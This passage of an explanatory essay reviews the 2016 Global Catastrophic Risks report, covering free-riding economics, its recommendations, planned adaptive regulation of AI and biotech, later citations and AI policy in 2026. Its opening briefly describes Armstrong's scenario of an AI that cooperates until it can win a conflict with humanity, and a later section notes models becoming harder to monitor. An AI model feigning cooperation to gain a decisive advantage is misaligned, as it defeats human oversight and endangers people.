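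These small, visible failures in today's models neither confirm nor refute Armstrong's argument. He was describing a system that could foresee whether it would win a conflict with humanity, and would cooperate until it could win. No country or company has yet used AI to gain the decisive advantage over all others that the 2014 brief warned of.

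## What it recommends, and what came of it

### Why markets and governments spend too little

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that institutions spend too little on global catastrophic risks. A standard economic explanation is that protection from such risks is an intergenerational public good. People everywhere share the benefit, including people not yet born, so no single actor has enough reason to pay for it. Farquhar and colleagues gave a fuller version of the argument in 2017.

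Markets fail to prevent global catastrophes because a company cannot charge everyone it protects. If a firm deflected an asteroid, people who had paid nothing would be as safe as its customers. Governments can raise taxes, but each one answers to a single country. Suppose a system for detecting new diseases costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm, spread evenly across the world's population. A country with 1% of the world's people receives $1 billion of that benefit, so it loses $9 billion if it builds the system alone, even though the world gains a net $90 billion. Each government does better by waiting for another to pay, which economists call free riding.

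Adding future generations widens the gap. If ten later generations would each benefit as much as the present one, the total benefit rises to $1.1 trillion, but the country's living voters still gain only $1 billion. The French science journalist Barthélémy (2016), in *Petite liste des catastrophes auxquelles vous avez pour le moment échappé*, thought the report was unlikely to prompt action, partly because unborn children do not vote.

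People also find it hard to respond to very large numbers. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the third group offered about 90 times less per bird than the first.

States can overcome free riding. Under the Montreal Protocol, which came into force in 1989, nearly all states agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although no central body could enforce the treaty and many of the benefits would go to later generations. Farquhar and colleagues accept that many existential risks may be much harder to deal with.

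Concern for future generations may not be necessary to justify more spending. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports it. The United States had about 320 million people in 2016. A measure that cut the chance of losing a tenth of them by one in a million would save 32 American lives on average. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies used at the time, the measure would be worth $320 million to the United States alone. A large country that refuses to pay even that much is failing its own citizens, and free riding cannot fully explain the refusal.

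### The recommendations

In HuffPost, Farquhar set out the main recommendations and the bodies that should act on them:

| Risk | Recommendation | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Continue non-proliferation and reduce stockpiles further | The international community and nuclear states |
| Pandemics | Plan for outbreaks that might kill very large numbers of people | The World Health Organization, national governments and other bodies |
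| Climate change | Improve schemes for cutting emissions, and possibly ban new coal plants that do not capture their carbon | All nations, with the coal ban for developed ones |
| AI, synthetic biology and geoengineering | Work closely with researchers and prepare planned adaptive risk regulation | Policymakers |
| Supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets | Study resilience and recovery, including alternative foods | Research communities |

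The case for smaller nuclear stockpiles is that they limit the damage a war could do. Farquhar noted that the total had already fallen from over 60,000 weapons to less than 10,000. But the report cites a model in which 4,000 are enough to cause a nuclear winter, so states would have to cut 10,000 by another 60% to rule that scenario out. Farquhar and colleagues also mention models in which a war with only 100 weapons puts two billion people at risk of starvation, though they say this might be pessimistic. Smaller arsenals do little to prevent false alarms like the one in 1995, so they would reduce the damage from a war more than the chance of one.

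The coal proposal is cautious. Farquhar wrote that developed nations "could commit" to a ban, and it would have left existing plants running. The case for acting early is stronger than that wording suggests. Farquhar and colleagues write that warming follows emissions by 25 to 50 years, and they expect 40% of the peak concentration of carbon dioxide to remain in the air 1,000 years later. A government that waits until warming is severe therefore cannot reverse it quickly by cutting emissions.

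Research on alternative foods is probably the easiest recommendation to carry out, because one country or charity can pay for it without waiting for a treaty.

### Planned adaptive risk regulation

Farquhar recommended a way of making rules for AI and biotechnology but did not specify what the rules should be. He thought these risks were especially hard to address because they were unprecedented. If a government regulates early, its rules may not suit the technology that eventually appears, but waiting may mean the rules come after the damage.

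Planned adaptive risk regulation is meant to avoid that choice. The International Risk Governance Council held a conference on it in London in January 2016, three months before the report came out. Its briefing for the speakers, *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015), reserves the term for policies whose designers commit early on to re-evaluating them periodically and set up a system for collecting the evidence that each re-evaluation will need.

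An AI rule of this kind might work as follows:

1. A law requires developers to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and to report the results and any accidents to a regulator.
2. Every two years, a panel of researchers reviews the reports.
3. If the panel finds that smaller models can also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the regulator lowers the threshold. If the tests find nothing year after year, it raises the threshold or drops the test.

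The original law contains the reporting duty, the review dates and the power to change the threshold, so the regulator does not need a new law each time the evidence changes.

Other fields already regulate this way. In the Netherlands, where 55% of the country is at risk of flooding, the authorities introduced planned revision of flood defences in the mid-1990s. But this approach is still rare. A 2010 survey that IRGC quotes found only five American programmes that tried to adapt routinely, including those for air pollution, aeroplane safety and drug safety.

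One drawback is that companies may invest less if they expect the rules to change. IRGC answers that the technology will change anyway, and that a scheduled review is easier to plan for than an abrupt overhaul after a crisis. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) opens with the point that regulation can itself cause harm. A review should therefore assess both the damage a rule has done and the damage it has prevented.

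A more serious problem is that global catastrophes offer few chances to learn. Drug regulators learn from side effects in individual patients, and aviation regulators from single crashes. But nobody can revise a rule in time if the first clear evidence against it is the death of a tenth of humanity. An AI regulator would have to rely on tests, near misses and small accidents, which may be poor guides to a large one. The reviews would also have to keep up with the technology, and two years between them may be too long for AI.

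### The 2017 report

*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, the Finnish-funded 2017 report by Farquhar and colleagues, is the clearest continuation of the 2016 survey. However, it is weak evidence of the survey's influence and is better seen as part of the same programme of work. Largely the same authors wrote both reports, and they held the first workshop for the 2017 report in February 2016, two months before the survey came out.

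The 2016 recommendations cover a wide range of risks, and some, such as disarmament, were long-standing aims of many governments. For the 2017 report, the authors looked for a few promising steps diplomats could take against existential risks in particular. They and other experts came up with 107 ideas, which the authors reduced to 17, then six, then three. They scored each idea on how much good it would do, how hard it would be and how much money and effort it already received. This method favours neglected subjects, which may be why the final list has nothing on nuclear stockpiles or emissions.

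The first proposal is to develop rules for research on solar radiation management, a form of geoengineering that cools the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. The field received only about $11 million in 2013. One danger is that a war or pandemic could suddenly stop a large cooling programme, and the planet would then warm very fast. Global Catastrophic Risks 2016 took no position on whether it was too early to make rules for using the technology.

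The second recommendation is to plan internationally for engineered pandemics and to rehearse the plans. It is more specific than in 2016 about what existing plans lacked: most were for natural outbreaks and for one country or region, and those for deliberate outbreaks mostly assumed known diseases such as smallpox. Rehearsals can change policy. The US government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen in 2002, partly because of a smallpox exercise.

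The third proposal is to draw more international attention to existential risk, for example through a United Nations resolution, courses for diplomats or an official who represents future generations. The report admits that all of this could happen and "yet lead to no tangible results".

None of the 17 shortlisted ideas was specifically about AI, even though the median expert in a cited survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. One reason may be that the shortlist excluded ideas relevant mainly to a single research community, and much AI safety work was then technical. As a result, the 2017 report did not develop the earlier call for adaptive regulation of AI.

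### Citations and later parallels

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) lists the 2016 report among studies that trace a path from a catastrophic event to mass deaths. Farquhar and colleagues also cite the report, on pandemics and in support of their statement that no event in the past few thousand years killed more than 20% of humanity. The first citation is better evidence of influence because it comes from a group outside the original team, at Cambridge, but it shows only that the report was part of the research literature.

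The 10% threshold is harder to trace. Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp use it in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2024), a study of the treaties and institutions that deal with these risks, but they could have taken it from several places, including *Resetting the frame*, which Rhodes co-wrote. Nor has it become a fixed standard. *Climate Endgame* (2022), which Kemp co-wrote, sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at a loss of 25% of the population and uses "global decimation risk" for a loss of 10%.

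There is less evidence that the report influenced policy. At a Brookings (2017) event in Washington, the host introduced the Foundation's vice chair, Mats Andersson, and mentioned the annual assessment that the Foundation produced with Oxford University. This shows that some people in Washington heard about the reports, but not that anyone acted on them. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018), name the Finnish-sponsored report of 2017 as a notable early step in policy, but do not include the 2016 report among their examples.

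Some later work resembles the report, but no connection has been demonstrated. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assessed six threats for the US government under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The nine risks on the 2016 chart are these six, with pandemics split into two kinds, plus geoengineering and unknown risks. RAND probably took its list from the Act, which names almost the same threats. RAND also considered whether each risk was likely to change over the next decade, which the 2016 report's ranking cannot show because it covers a single five-year period.

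The argument about underinvestment also reappeared in a minister's speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May. The minister blamed global public goods problems and costs that fall on later generations, and added a cause especially relevant to AI, which is that competition rewards capability more than safety. The similarity does not show that the speech drew on the report, because economists had used the theory of public goods for decades before 2016.

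### Alternatives to a list of risks

Researchers have also questioned the practice of studying one risk at a time. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a concern that research on sudden "knock out" events misses slower, more complex ways a civilisation might collapse. Work on past mass extinctions suggests that living communities had already lost resilience before an asteroid or volcano destroyed them. The criticism applies to the 2016 report's ranking, but only partly to the report as a whole, because it includes a part on how risks interact.

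Avin and colleagues divide each catastrophe into three components: the critical system that breaks down, the way the harm spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020), instead describes three successive layers of defence. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does.

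A virus that escapes from a laboratory shows how the two schemes differ:

| Scheme | Component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | Critical system | The human body, and then hospitals as staff fall ill |
| | Spread | The virus copies itself, and air travellers carry it |
| | Failed safeguard | A careless technician, a laboratory with too few staff, weak international monitoring |
| Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg | Prevention | Safer laboratories and fewer dangerous experiments |
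| | Response | Early detection, isolation and vaccines |
| | Resilience | Protected communities with enough food and medicine to survive |

The 2016 chart can place this disaster only under natural pandemic or engineered pandemic, and neither category shows what went wrong. A government using the first scheme can see that the causes include staffing and monitoring, so it needs experts on institutions as well as virologists. It can also find measures that help against several risks. Avin and colleagues argue that alternative foods may deserve more attention for this reason, but they add that a measure's cost, its effectiveness and the probability of the risks also matter.

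The second scheme is more useful for dividing a budget, because extinction requires all three layers to fail. Suppose the chance of a leak is 10%, the chance that a leak becomes a global pandemic is 10%, and the chance that such a pandemic kills everyone is 1%. The chance of extinction is then the product of the three, or 1 in 10,000. Halving any of them halves the result, so the government should target the one it can halve most cheaply. The estimates must account for layers failing together, since a virus that overwhelms hospitals also makes survivors harder to protect. The scheme also needs a small change to fit the 2016 definition, under which resilience would have to keep deaths below a tenth of humanity, which is much harder than keeping some people alive.

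### The AI recommendation in December 2026

Governments have partly done what the 2016 report recommended for AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute employs researchers to test advanced models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute is not a regulator, but adaptive regulation needs this kind of evidence. It also needs planned reviews, and the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to reconsider the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year.

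The United States is further behind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The bills respond to systems far more capable than any that existed in 2016, and their sponsors could have proposed them without having read the report. To count as planned adaptive regulation, any of them would also need a fixed schedule for revising its rules based on what the evaluators found.
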